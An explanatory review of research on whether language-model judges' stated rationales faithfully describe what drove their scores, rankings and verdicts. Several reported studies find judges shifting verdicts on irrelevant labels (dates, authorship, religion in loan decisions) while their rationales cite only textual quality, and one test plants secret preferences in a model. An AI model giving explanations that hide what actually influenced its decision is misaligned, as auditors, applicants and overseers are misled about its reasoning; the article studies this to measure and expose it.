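# How faithful are language models' explanations of their own scores, ratings and rankings?

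## How a language model gives a score or ranking, and what its explanation should get right

A large language model is a program that produces text by predicting one token (a word or piece of a word) after another. It can also evaluate text. For example, it can mark an essay using a marking scheme or choose between two answers to a question, and in many set-ups it also gives a few sentences of reasons. Researchers call a model in this role a judge and its stated reasons a rationale. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) follows an earlier survey in listing three uses for judges: measuring how well other systems perform, improving those systems during training, and producing or labelling data.

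Readers tend to treat a model's explanation of a score as an account of how the model reached it. An applicant reads the explanation to learn what to improve, and an auditor reads it to check that no improper factor influenced the score. Both assume that the stated reasons are the ones that influenced the score. The explanation alone cannot establish this, because a language model can write a sensible defence of almost any score.

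### One item, two items or a list

A language model can judge items in three ways. In pointwise judging, it scores one item on a fixed scale. In pairwise judging, it chooses between two items, sometimes with the option of a tie. In listwise judging, it ranks several items.

The forms can overlap. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, distinguish pairwise ranking, where the model only names the better text, from pairwise scoring, where it reads both texts in a single prompt and scores each. A model may favour a text because of its position in the prompt, so they ask twice, reversing the order the second time, and average the results. Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, define a judge's output as an ordering of the candidates and a free-text explanation that justifies the ordering.

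An explanation has to account for different things depending on whether the model gives a score or a ranking. For example, "the budget is thin" may be a good reason for a low score, but it is not a reason to prefer one proposal to another whose budget is equally thin.

### The printed score and the expected score

Before a model prints a digit, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. The printed score is either the most probable digit or a random draw from the distribution. People usually don't look at the other probabilities, which also carry information about the model's assessment.

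An expected score makes use of them. The evaluator takes the probability of each permitted score, rescales these probabilities so that they add up to 1, and averages the scores with the probabilities as weights:

$$E = \sum_k s_k \, p_k$$

where $s_k$ is a permitted score and $p_k$ its rescaled probability.

In an invented example, a model rates a grant proposal and assigns a probability of 0.2 to a score of 6, 0.5 to 7 and 0.3 to 8. It prints 7 because that is the most probable score. The expected score is 0.2 × 6 + 0.5 × 7 + 0.3 × 8 = 7.1. The model's rationale lists the proposal's clear aims as a strength and its budget as a weakness.

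If the model had sampled its score from the same distribution, it would have printed 6 20% of the time and 8 30% of the time. The proposal would be the same in each case, but a model writing its rationale after the score would have a different number to justify.

The same printed score can also reflect different assessments. Liu, James and colleagues (2026), in *JudgeMoE*, describe two judges that both print 4, one with nearly all its probability on 4 and the other with its probability spread over 3, 4 and 5. *TrustJudge* (2025) traces inconsistencies in judges' scores to the loss of this information and recommends the expected score, which preserves more of the distribution. Different distributions can still have the same expected score, however. A model with probability 0.45 on 6 and 0.55 on 8 would also give the grant proposal an expected score of 7.1, with no probability on 7.

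The discarded probabilities carry information about human preferences. Wang and colleagues compared the expected score with the most probable digit, using four judge models and two collections of answer pairs in which people had marked the better answer. The expected score was more accurate in 92 of 120 comparisons. Much of the advantage came from pairs where the most probable digits tied. On a nine-point scale, in one of the two collections, this happened for 17% of pairs with GPT-4o and 35% with the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B. The expected scores were 72% and 69% accurate on those tied pairs, where guessing would give about 50%. Liu and colleagues also found that expected scores performed better in most of their valid runs with newer small models, although the best scale, from 1 to 3 up to 1 to 100, varied by model and dataset.

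A two-way verdict has its own version of the expected score. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) adds up the probabilities of all the tokens that amount to "yes" and divides by the total for "yes" and "no" together:

$$p(\text{yes}) = \frac{\sum_{v \in \text{yes}} q(v)}{\sum_{v \in \text{yes}} q(v) + \sum_{v \in \text{no}} q(v)}$$

Here $q(v)$ is the model's probability for token $v$. The printed verdict reduces this quantity to a single bit. Both calculations need token probabilities, which not every provider offers. The commercial interface in that study returned only the 20 most probable tokens. Without token probabilities, an evaluator can run the judge many times and average the printed scores.

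Any test of a rationale depends on whether the model's score is taken to be the printed digit or the expected score. Suppose someone corrects the proposal's budget and the model's probabilities on 6, 7 and 8 shift to 0.1, 0.5 and 0.4. The expected score rises from 7.1 to 7.3, but the printed score is still 7. A test that recorded only the digit would wrongly indicate that the budget had no effect.

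### Faithful, plausible and correct

An explanation is usually considered faithful to the extent that it "accurately represents the reasoning process" that led to the model's output. This definition comes from Alon Jacovi and Yoav Goldberg, and is quoted in *The Probabilities Also Matter* (Siegel, Heess and colleagues, 2024). A plausible explanation is one that people find coherent and convincing. Whether the score is correct depends on the proposal and the marking standard, not on the explanation.

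People easily confuse a good argument for the right answer with an explanation of how the model reached it. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) cites the researcher Oana-Maria Camburu's warning that a sound argument for solving the task is independent of how the model decided.

In the grant example, suppose a panel of experts also settles on 7 and agrees that the budget is weak. The score is then correct and the rationale plausible. But if the name of a famous university raised the model's score and the budget had no effect on it, the rationale is unfaithful, and expertise about grants would not reveal this. A rationale that mentioned the name's influence would be faithful, though most readers would consider the name a bad reason for a 7.

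*A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) describes a Thai bar-exam essay that three human examiners marked 1, 7 and 8, and three language models marked 5.5, 5.5 and 6. The harshest examiner and the model Claude 4.6 Opus noticed the same flaw, that the candidate had not cited Section 1023/1, the provision that decides the case. The examiner gave minimal credit, while Claude called the reasoning acceptable in its justification and gave 5.5. Claude's justification does not show that the missing section lowered its score, or by how much. It also cannot show that 5.5 was the right mark, since the examiners themselves were seven points apart, even though it is specific and knowledgeable enough that a law lecturer might accept it.

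Plausible explanations are often faithful too, so it is hard to tell when one is only plausible. Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025), in *Faithfulness of LLM Self-Explanations for Commonsense Tasks*, tested 62 models and found that larger ones gave more faithful explanations by their measures. They also compared models trained to follow instructions with models that simply imitated explanations written by people, and found no clear difference in faithfulness. They suggest that if a task has one natural solution, a competent model and a person will rely on the same factors, so a humanlike explanation will match the model's behaviour whether or not it describes the model's own process. The same doubt applies when a model explains a grant proposal's score by praising its clear aims, because reviewers ordinarily write such praise. The informative cases are those in which the score depends on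 something a reviewer would not think to mention, or would not want to.

"Faithfulness" also has an unrelated meaning in this field. Han, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?*, had a judge in Amazon's Bedrock service rate 3,560 one-sentence interpretations of interview excerpts. The service returns a number and a short explanation for each of several metrics. One metric, called Faithfulness, measures whether the interpretation stays within what the interview supports. This is a property of the text being rated, so a judge could measure it well and still misdescribe its own reasons.

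### Describing the process and taking part in it

Researchers have used "faithful" in two senses, which Siegel and colleagues call explanatory and causal faithfulness. An explanation has explanatory faithfulness if it reflects how the model decided. It has causal faithfulness if the decision also depends on the explanation, so that a different explanation would have led to a different answer.

The order of writing limits which of these is possible. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, sets out the two arrangements, with $x$ for the input, $\hat{y}$ for the answer and $z$ for the explanation. When the model answers first,

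$$\hat{y} \sim p(\hat{y} \mid x), \qquad z \sim p(z \mid x, \hat{y}),$$

the answer depends on the input alone, and the explanation on both the input and the answer. When the model explains first,

$$z \sim p(z \mid x), \qquad \hat{y} \sim p(\hat{y} \mid x, z),$$

the explanation is part of what the model works from when it answers. A post hoc rationale, one written after the score, therefore cannot be causally faithful. It can still be an accurate description, as a driver can say truthfully after the event why she braked. Reasons that come first are able to affect the score, but the arrangement does not guarantee that they do. (How the order changes the scores themselves is the subject of the next section.)

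Siegel and colleagues give two reasons to measure the properties separately. First, a capable model may not need to write anything down to solve a task, so its written reasoning may have little influence on the answer. Second, reasoning that does influence the answer may not be informative, because a model could come to use words in ways that a human reader would misunderstand. Suppose the grant model writes its reasons before its score, and the word "solid" makes a 7 more likely whatever it refers to. The score would then depend on the text, but a reader would learn nothing true about how the budget affected the score.

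Either property is difficult to check, for a reason that Sun states plainly: nobody can observe the model's decision process directly, so every test relies on a proxy. An attempt by Tapwal and colleagues to write the ideal as an equation illustrates the trouble. They call an explanation $e$ faithful if

$$\Pr(r \mid X, e) = \Pr(r \mid X),$$

that is, if knowledge of the explanation makes no difference to the probability of a ranking $r$, given the features $X$ of the texts. This is too strict for a judge that draws its answers at random. With such a judge the chance of a 7 for the grant proposal is 0.5, but a rationale that ends "hence a 7" raises it to 1 for anyone who reads it, however accurate the rationale may be. Tapwal and colleagues do not try to verify the equation. They alter details that ought not to matter and measure whether the rankings and explanations change.

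### What a number adds

Much of the work on faithful explanations concerns labels, such as whether one sentence contradicts another. Knowing which factors an explanation mentions is useful for a label, but a score also has a size, and an explanation can name the right factor and still misdescribe how that factor affected the score.

Suppose the grant rationale adds that the weak budget "lowered the score substantially". An evaluator replaces the budget with a well-justified one, leaves everything else unchanged and recomputes the expected score, which was originally 7.1.

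| New expected score | What it implies about the rationale |
|---|---|
| 7.9 | Right about the factor, its direction and its size |
| 7.15 | Right about the factor and its direction, wrong about its size |
| 6.8 | Right that the budget mattered, wrong about the direction |
| 7.1 | Wrong that the budget mattered, at least for this change |

*Walk the Talk?* (2025) defines faithfulness as the agreement between how much each concept in a question affects the model's answer and how much the model's explanations imply it does. A faithful model should cite concepts with large effects often and concepts with negligible effects rarely. This is stricter than checking that nothing important is missing, a test that a rationale could pass by mentioning everything.

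Letzgus, Wagner and colleagues (2021) argue in *Toward Explainable AI for Regression Models* that an explanation of a predicted quantity needs a reference value. In their example, two bidders at an auction offer 1,100 and 900, and the item sells for the higher bid. If the price is measured from zero, both bidders share the credit for it about equally. If the seller values the item at 1,000 and would not sell it for less, the question becomes why the price exceeded 1,000, and only the first bidder contributed to that. The correct explanation therefore depends on the reference value, even when the bids stay the same.

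Similarly, the grant proposal's clear aims may explain why it got 7 rather than 6, and its budget may explain why it didn't get 8. If a rationale lists one strength and one weakness, the reader has to guess which comparison each one explains. The printed and expected scores can also need different explanations, because a feature that moves probability from 8 to 6 lowers the expected score but may leave 7 as the most probable digit.

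A true reason may also not tell the reader what would change the result. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar, 2026) studied models that explain decisions made by fixed rules, where the correct reasons are known exactly. In one case, a family applying for public housing has too many assets and also owns a suitable home, either of which disqualifies it. A model's explanation cites only the assets, so a family that brings them under the limit and applies again will be refused again. Of 17,859 explanations that gave at least one true reason in full, 37% named nothing whose correction would have reversed the decision. That figure does not carry over to models used as judges, because these models were explaining a rule system's decisions and not their own scores, but the same problem could arise with any score. If the grant proposal has a second flaw that would hold it at 7 regardless, "the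 budget is weak" may be accurate, but fixing the budget would not raise the score.

### The missing tests

For some years, research on language models as judges paid little attention to whether their explanations were faithful. Chehbouni and colleagues examined this use of language models with concepts from measurement theory, the branch of social science concerned with whether a measurement captures what it is meant to. They cite four studies in which asking a judge for its reasons could bring its scores closer to human ones and was supposed to make the judge more transparent. None of the four tested whether the explanations were faithful. They either left the explanations unevaluated or looked at other qualities, such as coherence and stability across runs. In measurement theory, this establishes only face validity, meaning that the results look plausible.

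The review covers commonly cited work and is not exhaustive, so someone may already have run such a test by August 2025. But it does show that influential papers had recommended judges' explanations as a source of transparency without checking them. Researchers have since begun to check them, including Tapwal and colleagues in 2026. The sections below discuss each of the available tests.

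## Whether the reasons come before or after the number

A model's stated reasons can influence its score only if it writes them before the score, and even then they may not. Reasons written afterwards may still share a cause with the score. For example, a proposal's thin budget could both lower its score and lead the model to mention the budget afterwards.

A model may decide on a score before it writes the reasons a user sees, even if those reasons appear above the score. Many recent models write out reasoning before they answer, and users often see only a summary of it or nothing at all. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) includes a training prompt with the usual arrangement, in which the model puts its reasoning inside one pair of tags and only the final answer inside another. A model used as a judge may settle on a 7 in the hidden reasoning,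 then write the visible reasons to explain it. With open models, an experimenter can rule this out by supplying a reasoning block that is already closed and empty. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did this with Qwen3 models in *BoRP*, though only to match the format the models expect.

A verdict can also form inside the network before it is easy to detect. *Opening LLM Judges* (Mukherjee and Sitaram, 2026) copied internal activations from one run of a judge into another and checked whether the verdict changed. Across 41 judges, the copied activations began to flip the verdict at a median of 58% of the way through the layers, while a simple decoder could not read the verdict until about 91%. When judges scored a single answer against a rubric, the decision formed later, in the last tenth of the layers. These results suggest that it would be hard to confirm that a score was still undecided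 when the judge began writing its reasons. They do not show that judges decide before writing their reasons, because the measurements were taken at the step that produces the verdict.

### Scores under the two orders

Chen, Chu and Nakayama (2024), in *LLM as a Scorer*, ran an early test of output order. They asked four GPT models to rate 25 sets of machine-written dialogues from 1 (no issues) to 10 (severe problems). With one version of GPT-4 and one prompt format, ratings were harsher on average when the reasons came before the score (5.34) than when they came after it (3.26). The reasons were similar in both cases, so a reader could hardly have told from them which rating they accompanied.

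When the same model gave only a score, the mean was 3.13, close to the score-first figure, as expected if reasons written afterwards have no effect. But a later version of GPT-4 had a mean of 6.74 with no reasons, 7.69 with the score first and 7.54 with the reasons first. The rise from 6.74 to 7.69 presumably comes from the prompt, which now included the instruction to "point out the issues", since reasons written after the score cannot have raised it. Comparing a prompt that asks for reasons with one that doesn't therefore mixes the effect of the request with the effect of the reasons.

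The gap also depended on the rest of the prompt. Chen and colleagues had added five special rules, including one to prioritize the number of issues over their impact. When they removed the rules and rescored one set of dialogues, the scores differed less between formats. They did not compare the ratings with human ones, so their results cannot show which order is more accurate.

In *Teach-to-Reason with Scoring*, Do, Ryu and Lee (2025) found that a small model's essay scores agreed more closely with human markers' when the score came before the rationale. They trained the model to score traits such as content and organisation and to write a one-sentence rationale for each score. They measured agreement by quadratic weighted kappa, on which 1 is perfect agreement and large disagreements lower the value more than small ones. Average agreement across traits was 0.711 with the score first and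 0.682 with the rationale first. Across essay questions, the averages were 0.729 and 0.706 respectively. They describe the score-first predictions as more stable, but these figures measure agreement with human markers, not consistency across repeated runs.

In a sample of 100, GPT-4 also rated the score-first rationales higher for coherence, accuracy, completeness and specificity. None of these criteria measures faithfulness. The closest is accuracy, which meant that the rationale matched the essay's real strengths and weaknesses. GPT-4 saw the essay, the score and the rationale, so it could judge whether the rationale was plausible but could not determine what had influenced the score.

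The small model's training is a further reason for doubt. It learned to write rationales from examples that a larger model, Llama 3.1 70B, wrote after being given human examiners' marks. When Llama marked essays itself, its agreement with those examiners was only 0.401, so it must often have written rationales for marks it would not have given. For example, the examiners gave a short essay about patience 2 out of 6 for organisation, and Llama wrote that the essay had no clear conclusion. When Llama marked the same essay without the examiners' mark, it gave 3 and wrote that the writer had attempted a story with "a clear beginning and end".

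Learning to write rationales during training improved the small model's scores. Without them, its agreement averaged 0.664 over traits. But the model wrote each essay's rationale after the score, so the rationale could not affect that score.

*Rationale Behind Essay Scores* (2024) uses the word "faithfulness" for a test in which small scoring models read only the rationales for essay scores. Most of the models reached over 80% of the performance they had when reading the essays. This shows that the rationales contain information about essay quality, but they could contain it without describing how any model arrived at a score.

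In a newer comparison, Sun and colleagues found no benefit from putting the reasons first. They had three Qwen models rate conversations from 1 to 5 and measured the models' agreement with human experts using Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

| Model | Reasons first | Score first | Score only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.245 | 0.564 | 0.565 |
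| Qwen3-14B | 0.577 | 0.587 | 0.620 |
| Qwen3-Max | 0.690 | 0.733 | 0.697 |

The score-first prompt in this comparison told the model to form a rationale and then assign a score, but to print the score before the rationale. Unless the model reasoned in a hidden block, it had nowhere to write the rationale before giving the score.

Other judges do seem to depend on writing their reasons first. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) compared judges that wrote an explanation before the verdict with the same judges answering directly. Many were less consistent without the explanation. On the harder comparisons, weaker models such as Qwen3-30B got much worse, while a few of the strongest, including DeepSeek-V3, stayed about the same or improved slightly.

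### Changing the reasons and watching the score

A more direct test is to stop the judge after it writes its reasons but before it gives a score, alter the reasons, and then let it continue. Lanham and colleagues introduced several versions in 2023 for models that reason step by step, and Bentham, Stringham and Marasović (2024) summarise them in *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*. Cutting the reasoning short tests whether the later steps matter, and inserting a mistake tests whether the content does. Paraphrasing the reasoning tests whether the model depends on the exact wording, and replacing it with filler tests whether the model merely benefits from producing more tokens. With a judge, the experimenter can also substitute a rationale that argues for a different score.

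*LIFT* (2025) measures the effect of replacing one step as the drop in the log-probability of the original answer:

$$F(r_i) = \log p(a \mid q, r) - \log p(a \mid q, r^{(i)})$$

Here $q$ is the question, $a$ is the answer, $r$ is the full reasoning, and $r^{(i)}$ is the same reasoning with step $i$ replaced. A larger value means the answer depended more on step $i$.

This formula suits answers that are right or wrong, but it can miss a change in a score, so the difference in expected score is a better measure for a judge. Suppose the judge of the grant proposal writes its reasons first, and its probabilities for 6, 7 and 8 are again 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3. An experimenter changes "the aims are clear" to "the aims are vague", and the probabilities become 0.4, 0.5 and 0.1. $F$ is zero because the probability of 7 has not changed, but the expected score has fallen from 7.1 to 6.7.

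Editing a model's reasoning can also change its output without showing that the output depends on the reasoning. *Does RAG Know When Retrieval Is Wrong?* (2026) tested question-answering systems that consult documents, some of which contradict what the model knows. It added a sentence to Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning saying that the model would trust the documents completely and that no conflict existed. Accuracy fell from 63.7% to 61.1% with ordinary step-by-step reasoning, and from 78.1% to 28.0% with another method, called CDD. Even the larger drop may not show that the answer depends on the reasoning, because the added sentence is an instruction as well as a false claim, and the model may simply have obeyed it. A substituted rationale that ends "so this deserves a 4" has the same problem, because the judge can copy the number without using the argument. The substitute should argue for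 the lower score without naming it.

The judge may also reject the planted argument. *RFEval* (2026), which adds counter-arguments to models' reasoning, defines faithfulness as requiring that the output keep a consistent position and that the reasoning influence what follows. A change of position can still count as consistent if the text identifies the premise or step it is rejecting. A judge can therefore explain why the planted claim about vague aims is wrong and return to its original view without contradicting itself, but it does contradict itself if it accepts the claim and still gives the original score.

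### When the score does not move

It is tempting to conclude from an unchanged score that the reasons were only decoration. Lanham and colleagues drew this kind of conclusion from a simpler test, which asks how often a model gives the same answer with and without written reasoning:

$$U = \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{x \in D} \mathbb{1}\left[\text{answer without reasoning} = \text{answer with reasoning}\right]$$

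The sum counts the matching answers over a set of questions $D$. Lanham and colleagues treated a high $U$ as a sign of unfaithfulness, because the model would have given the same answer anyway.

Bentham and colleagues repeated the test with three other families of models on multiple-choice questions and found two problems. The first was that some weak models had a high $U$ because they favoured a particular letter, whatever the question. Bentham and colleagues corrected for this by dividing $U$ by the rate at which a model chose the same letter after the options were shuffled. The second problem was that the corrected measure followed accuracy closely ($R^2$ = 0.74, against 0.025 before the correction), so more accurate models scored as less faithful. Bentham and colleagues doubt that this is a real finding about faithfulness, and suggest that a capable model may already contain the information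 its written steps would state and use it even when it writes nothing down.

The same objection applies to judges. A strong judge could notice a thin budget while reading a proposal, decide on a 7 before writing anything, and then give the budget as its reason. Removing the reason would leave the score at 7, but the reason would still be true. In the terms of the previous section, the rationale would have explanatory faithfulness without causal faithfulness. Judges can also favour one score, as models can favour one answer letter. A judge that gives almost every proposal a 7 will give the same score with and without reasons, so an evaluator should first check how often it gives different proposals the same score.

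An unchanged score therefore shows that the judge did not need the text, but it does not show whether the text is accurate. A changed score shows that the text had an effect, but something the text omits, such as the university's name, may also have affected the score. The test is most useful when a judge cannot score reliably without writing first, because the text must then be contributing to the score. There may be few such cases with the strongest judges.

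### Reward models checked for their reasons

A reward model is a judge whose verdicts are used to train another model. A generative reward model writes reasons before its verdict, but its own training usually rewards only the verdict. In 2026 several groups began checking the reasons too.

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, compared judges' reasons with those of human experts. They split each expert's explanation into separate points, had the judge list its reasons before choosing between two answers, and used another model to match the two lists. Each reason could count only once. Their measure, rationale consistency, is the average share of the human points that the judge recovered:

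$$RC = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{k=1}^{N} \frac{S_k}{|R_k|}$$

where $S_k$ is the best total matching score for comparison $k$ and $|R_k|$ is the number of human points. Even the best of 19 models reached only about 0.4. OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini chose the right answer about equally often, but o3-mini's rationale consistency was almost 50% lower.

In one comparison, the task was to write advertisements of at most 100 characters for a product called Tips. Both models chose the experts' preferred answer. o3 found that the other answer broke the limit and left out the product's name, and its explanation matched three of the experts' four points. o3-mini praised the winner for announcing that its advertisements were under 100 characters and for using emoji, which matched none of the experts' points.

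Wang and colleagues treat such cases as right verdicts reached for the wrong reasons. This assumes that the stated reasons were the real ones, which the measure does not test. If o3-mini did choose the winner because of its label and emoji, its rationale was a faithful explanation even though it was a poor argument. Conversely, a model could learn to list the points experts make without basing its verdict on them.

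In Wang and colleagues' training experiments, rewarding only correct verdicts lowered rationale consistency from 0.25 to 0.21, while rewarding the reasons as well raised it to 0.37. With verdict-only training, the proportion of reasons that praised one answer without comparing it to the other rose from 18% to 62%. They suspect that the model often picks the winner first and then praises it, although they infer this from the wording of the reasons. When they rewarded only the reasons, the model produced verdicts that contradicted its reasoning, even though it wrote the reasons first.

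A judgment counts as incorrect under the checking prompt in *R-Align* (2026) if its reasons miss or conflict with the expert's main points. *ConsistRM* (2026) rewards critiques that resemble the model's other critiques of the same input, on the theory that agreement signals reliability, but a model can repeatedly give the same false account of how it reached its judgment.

Sun, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Judging the Justification*, do without expert explanations. Their method, DeCert, gives a rationale three scores between 0 and 1: soundness (whether its claims are supported), coverage (whether it addresses the important issues) and decision support (whether the verdict follows from it). The overall quality is their geometric mean:

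$$Q = (S_{\text{sound}} \times S_{\text{cover}} \times S_{\text{decide}})^{1/3}$$

A rationale with scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 gets 0.43 rather than the ordinary average of 0.63, so good claims cannot make up for a verdict that does not follow from them. Before training on these scores, 21.5% of rationales had a verdict that did not follow from their claims. Training reduced this to 3.3%. It also made the judges less likely to contradict themselves when the order of the two answers was swapped.

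Sun, Bai and colleagues then edited one answer in each of 1,000 pairs so that an important issue changed, and checked whether the rationale changed to match. For a judge based on Llama 3.1 8B, the share of rationales that updated their assessment of the issue rose from 64.5% before training to 88.9% after it. The share that repeated a claim the edit had made false fell from 34.0% to 11.1%. This shows that the rationale responds to the answers, but so would one written by a careful commentator explaining someone else's decision. Sun, Bai and colleagues accept that their analyses do not establish that the rationales reflect how the model decides.

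## Whether a rationale admits the influence of an irrelevant label

Researchers can test a judge's reasons by showing it two answers to a question, each with a label such as the year it was supposedly written, then swapping the labels and asking again. Since the answers stay the same, any change in the verdict must come from the labels or from chance. The researchers also count how many rationales mention a label.

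In the grant example, an experimenter would move the famous university's name to a rival proposal and check whether that proposal then got the higher score.

### Swapping the dates on two answers

Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025), in *The Silent Judge*, ran this test on GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They used 100 pairs of answers from ELI5, a collection of plain-language explanations from Reddit, and 100 pairs of short stories from LitBench, a creative writing benchmark. Each model had to pick the better text in each pair and add "a brief explanation of why this response is better". One set of labels dated one text to 2025 and the other to 1950. A second set attributed the texts to a human, an expert, a language model or an unknown source.

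When the first factual answer had the 2025 label and the second the 1950 label, GPT-4o chose the first 72% of the time. With the labels swapped, it chose the first 42% of the time, a shift of 30 percentage points. Gemini's choices shifted by 16 points. No rationale from either model mentioned a label, and the reasons given were qualities such as clarity and completeness.

*The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026) extended the test to six judges and six kinds of label: date, source, and the author's age, gender, ethnicity and education. It again used 100 pairs from each collection. For date labels on factual answers, GPT-4o shifted by 30 points and never mentioned the date. These are the same figures as in 2025, so they should not count as a second confirmation. Llama 3 70B shifted by 37 points and never mentioned the date either. Gemma 3 27B mentioned the date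 in 46% of its rationales and Qwen3-235B in 57%, but they shifted about as much as the other two, by 37 and 32 points.

Rationales for the stories almost never mentioned the label. Each cell below gives the shift in percentage points, then the share of rationales that mentioned the label.

| Judge | 2025 over 1950 | Human over language model | Educated over uneducated |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 16 / 0% | 16 / 0% | 8 / 1.5% |
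| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 9 / 1% | 7 / 0% | 19 / 3% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 31 / 0% | 45 / 1.5% | 35 / 6.5% |
| Qwen3-235B | 29 / 5% | 25 / 0% | 74 / 13% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 71 / 0% | 25 / 0% | 65 / 1.5% |
| Llama 3 70B | 14 / 0% | 11 / 0% | 46 / 5.5% |

When labels gave the author's age, Claude 3 Haiku shifted by 29 points towards stories by "old" authors, and none of the six judges mentioned age when judging stories. Gender labels shifted judgments by at most 6 points towards women and 4 towards men, and no judge mentioned them. Averaged over all judges and labels, the shift was about 23 points for stories, with a mention rate of 2%, and about 18 points for factual answers, with a mention rate of 10%.

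Marioriyad and colleagues suggest that judges rely more on shortcuts when the criteria are open-ended, which could explain the larger shifts. The lower mention rate may simply reflect judges imitating ordinary reviews. Reviewers commonly praise a factual answer as "more up to date", but would hardly ever say that about a story. A judge that imitates them would mention the date only where they usually do, whether or not the date influenced its judgment.

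The labels may be relevant, since a scientific explanation from 1950 could well be out of date and an expert's answer is more likely to be right. It would not be absurd to consider them, though the judge had the full text and could have assessed that instead. But if the date decided the verdict, a rationale that credits only the answer's clarity is unfaithful, even if it was reasonable to consider the date.

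### What a 30-point shift measures

Both papers define the shift as the share of verdicts that change when the labels are swapped, but their tables report the difference between two selection rates. The negative values for gender show this, since a share cannot be negative.

The two quantities can be far apart. Let $a$ be the fraction of pairs in which the text with the 2025 label wins both times, and $b$ the fraction in which the text with the 1950 label wins both times. In all other pairs the same text wins whichever label it has. Then

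$$\text{share of changed verdicts} = a + b, \qquad \text{difference in selection rates} = a - b.$$

On factual answers, GPT-4o's selection rates were 72% and 42%, a shift of 30 percentage points. At least 30% of its verdicts changed, and the share could be as high as 86%, because changes in opposite directions cancel out in the reported shift.

The distinction between the net shift and the number of verdicts changed matters more when the shift is small. If gender labels moved 15% of verdicts towards the male author and another 15% towards the female author, the reported shift would be zero. Marioriyad and colleagues conclude that judges are effectively insensitive to gender labels, but their figures show only that the judges had no consistent preference for one gender.

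Chance can also change verdicts. With 100 pairs, the standard error of GPT-4o's 30-point shift is between about 5 and 9 points, depending on $a$ and $b$, so the shift is too large to be due to sampling chance. The gender shifts are small enough that they could be due to chance. Setting a model's temperature to zero makes it choose the most probable token each time, but this doesn't guarantee the same answer twice. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, sent identical comparisons to GPT-4o twice at temperature zero. Its verdict changed in 4.6% of comparisons drawn from varied user requests and 1.5% of those with a definite answer.

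They correct for this by subtracting the changes that repetition alone produces:

$$E = (1 - R) - (1 - C) = C - R$$

$R$ is the share of verdicts that stay the same when the label is added, and $C$ is the share that stay the same when the prompt is repeated unchanged. If a label changes 20% of verdicts and repetition changes 5%, the excess $E$ is 15 percentage points.

Counting changed verdicts can also miss an effect, just as a printed digit can hide a change in the expected score. Lukassen and colleagues mainly studied typed decision models, which return a probability for each permitted answer and write no text. For four of the nine kinds of cue they tested, the cue moved the typical model's probability by more than 0.10 without changing the verdict on 19–24% of prompts. The verdict changed about as often. For most cues, close decisions changed more often, with 30% of verdicts flipping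 when their probability was below 0.6 and 3% when it was above 0.9.

### Mentioning a label without being influenced by it

Marioriyad and colleagues (2025) describe a faithful judge as one that rarely shifts its judgment in response to a label, such as a date, and often mentions the label as a reason. These requirements conflict, because a judge that ignores the label has no reason to cite it, and its rationale is wrong if it does.

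On factual answers, Qwen3-235B mentioned the authors' supposed ethnicity in 46% of its rationales, and its shift was 3 points. Gemma mentioned it in 25%, and its shift was zero. Both judges seem to have written about a label that had little effect on them, unless many individual changes cancelled out.

Another weakness of the mention rate is that it covers all rationales, not just those where the label changed the verdict. Qwen's 57% for date labels comes from about 200 rationales, two for each pair, so about 86 did not mention the date. A shift of 32 points requires at least 32 changed pairs, or 64 rationales, and all 64 could be among those 86. The 57% therefore does not establish that Qwen disclosed the date's influence when it changed the verdict. GPT-4o's rate of zero is easier to interpret because it must also hold for the rationales where the label changed the verdict.

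Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, avoid both problems. They tested seven models on hiring, loan and university admission decisions, using two versions of each application that differed in one attribute, and examined only the pairs in which the decision flipped. An attribute counts as an unmentioned influence if the flips favour one version by more than chance would produce and the model cites the attribute as a reason in no more than 30% of the flipped pairs. Repeating the attribute while summarising the application does not count as citing it.

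Religion influenced Claude Sonnet 4's loan decisions. Across 2,500 applications, the model approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, and it cited religion in only 12.4% of the cases where changing the applicant's religion changed the decision. In one pair of applications with identical debts and income, the model treated the debt as an insurmountable problem in one version and as outweighed by creditworthiness in the other.

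Arcuschin and colleagues tested the method by instructing Gemma 3 27B to favour or disfavour particular attributes, either openly or without mentioning it. The true influence was therefore known in advance, which is rare. The method detected 34 of the 40 secret preferences and correctly excluded all 40 open ones.

Counting mentions still requires judgment, because a model can mention an attribute without admitting that it influenced the decision. Grok 4.1 Fast mentioned one race-related attribute in 67.5% of its ordinary responses, compared with 6% for GPT-4.1. It sometimes used such attributes as arguments, but in loan decisions it also called them "noted but irrelevant to financial underwriting". The method counts such a dismissal as a disclosure, so Grok may look more open than it was. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), which measures how often models flag a biasing hint in arithmetic problems,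 describes a mention as a surface pattern, not evidence that the hint drove the answer. A model that flagged every problem would also score well, and ruling this out would require matching problems with no hint.

### Whether a short rationale should be expected to mention it

In both studies, Marioriyad and colleagues asked the judge to explain briefly why one response was better, not what had influenced its choice. Any short explanation leaves out most of what contributed to a decision, and the question could reasonably be read as being about the merits of the text.

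This excuse covers only minor influences. When swapping the labels flips the verdict, the judge has praised one answer for its quality in the first run and the other in the second, although neither text changed. Both answers may have the qualities it cites, but those qualities cannot explain why the winner changed. A reader who relied on either rationale would wrongly expect the verdict to stay the same if the dates changed.

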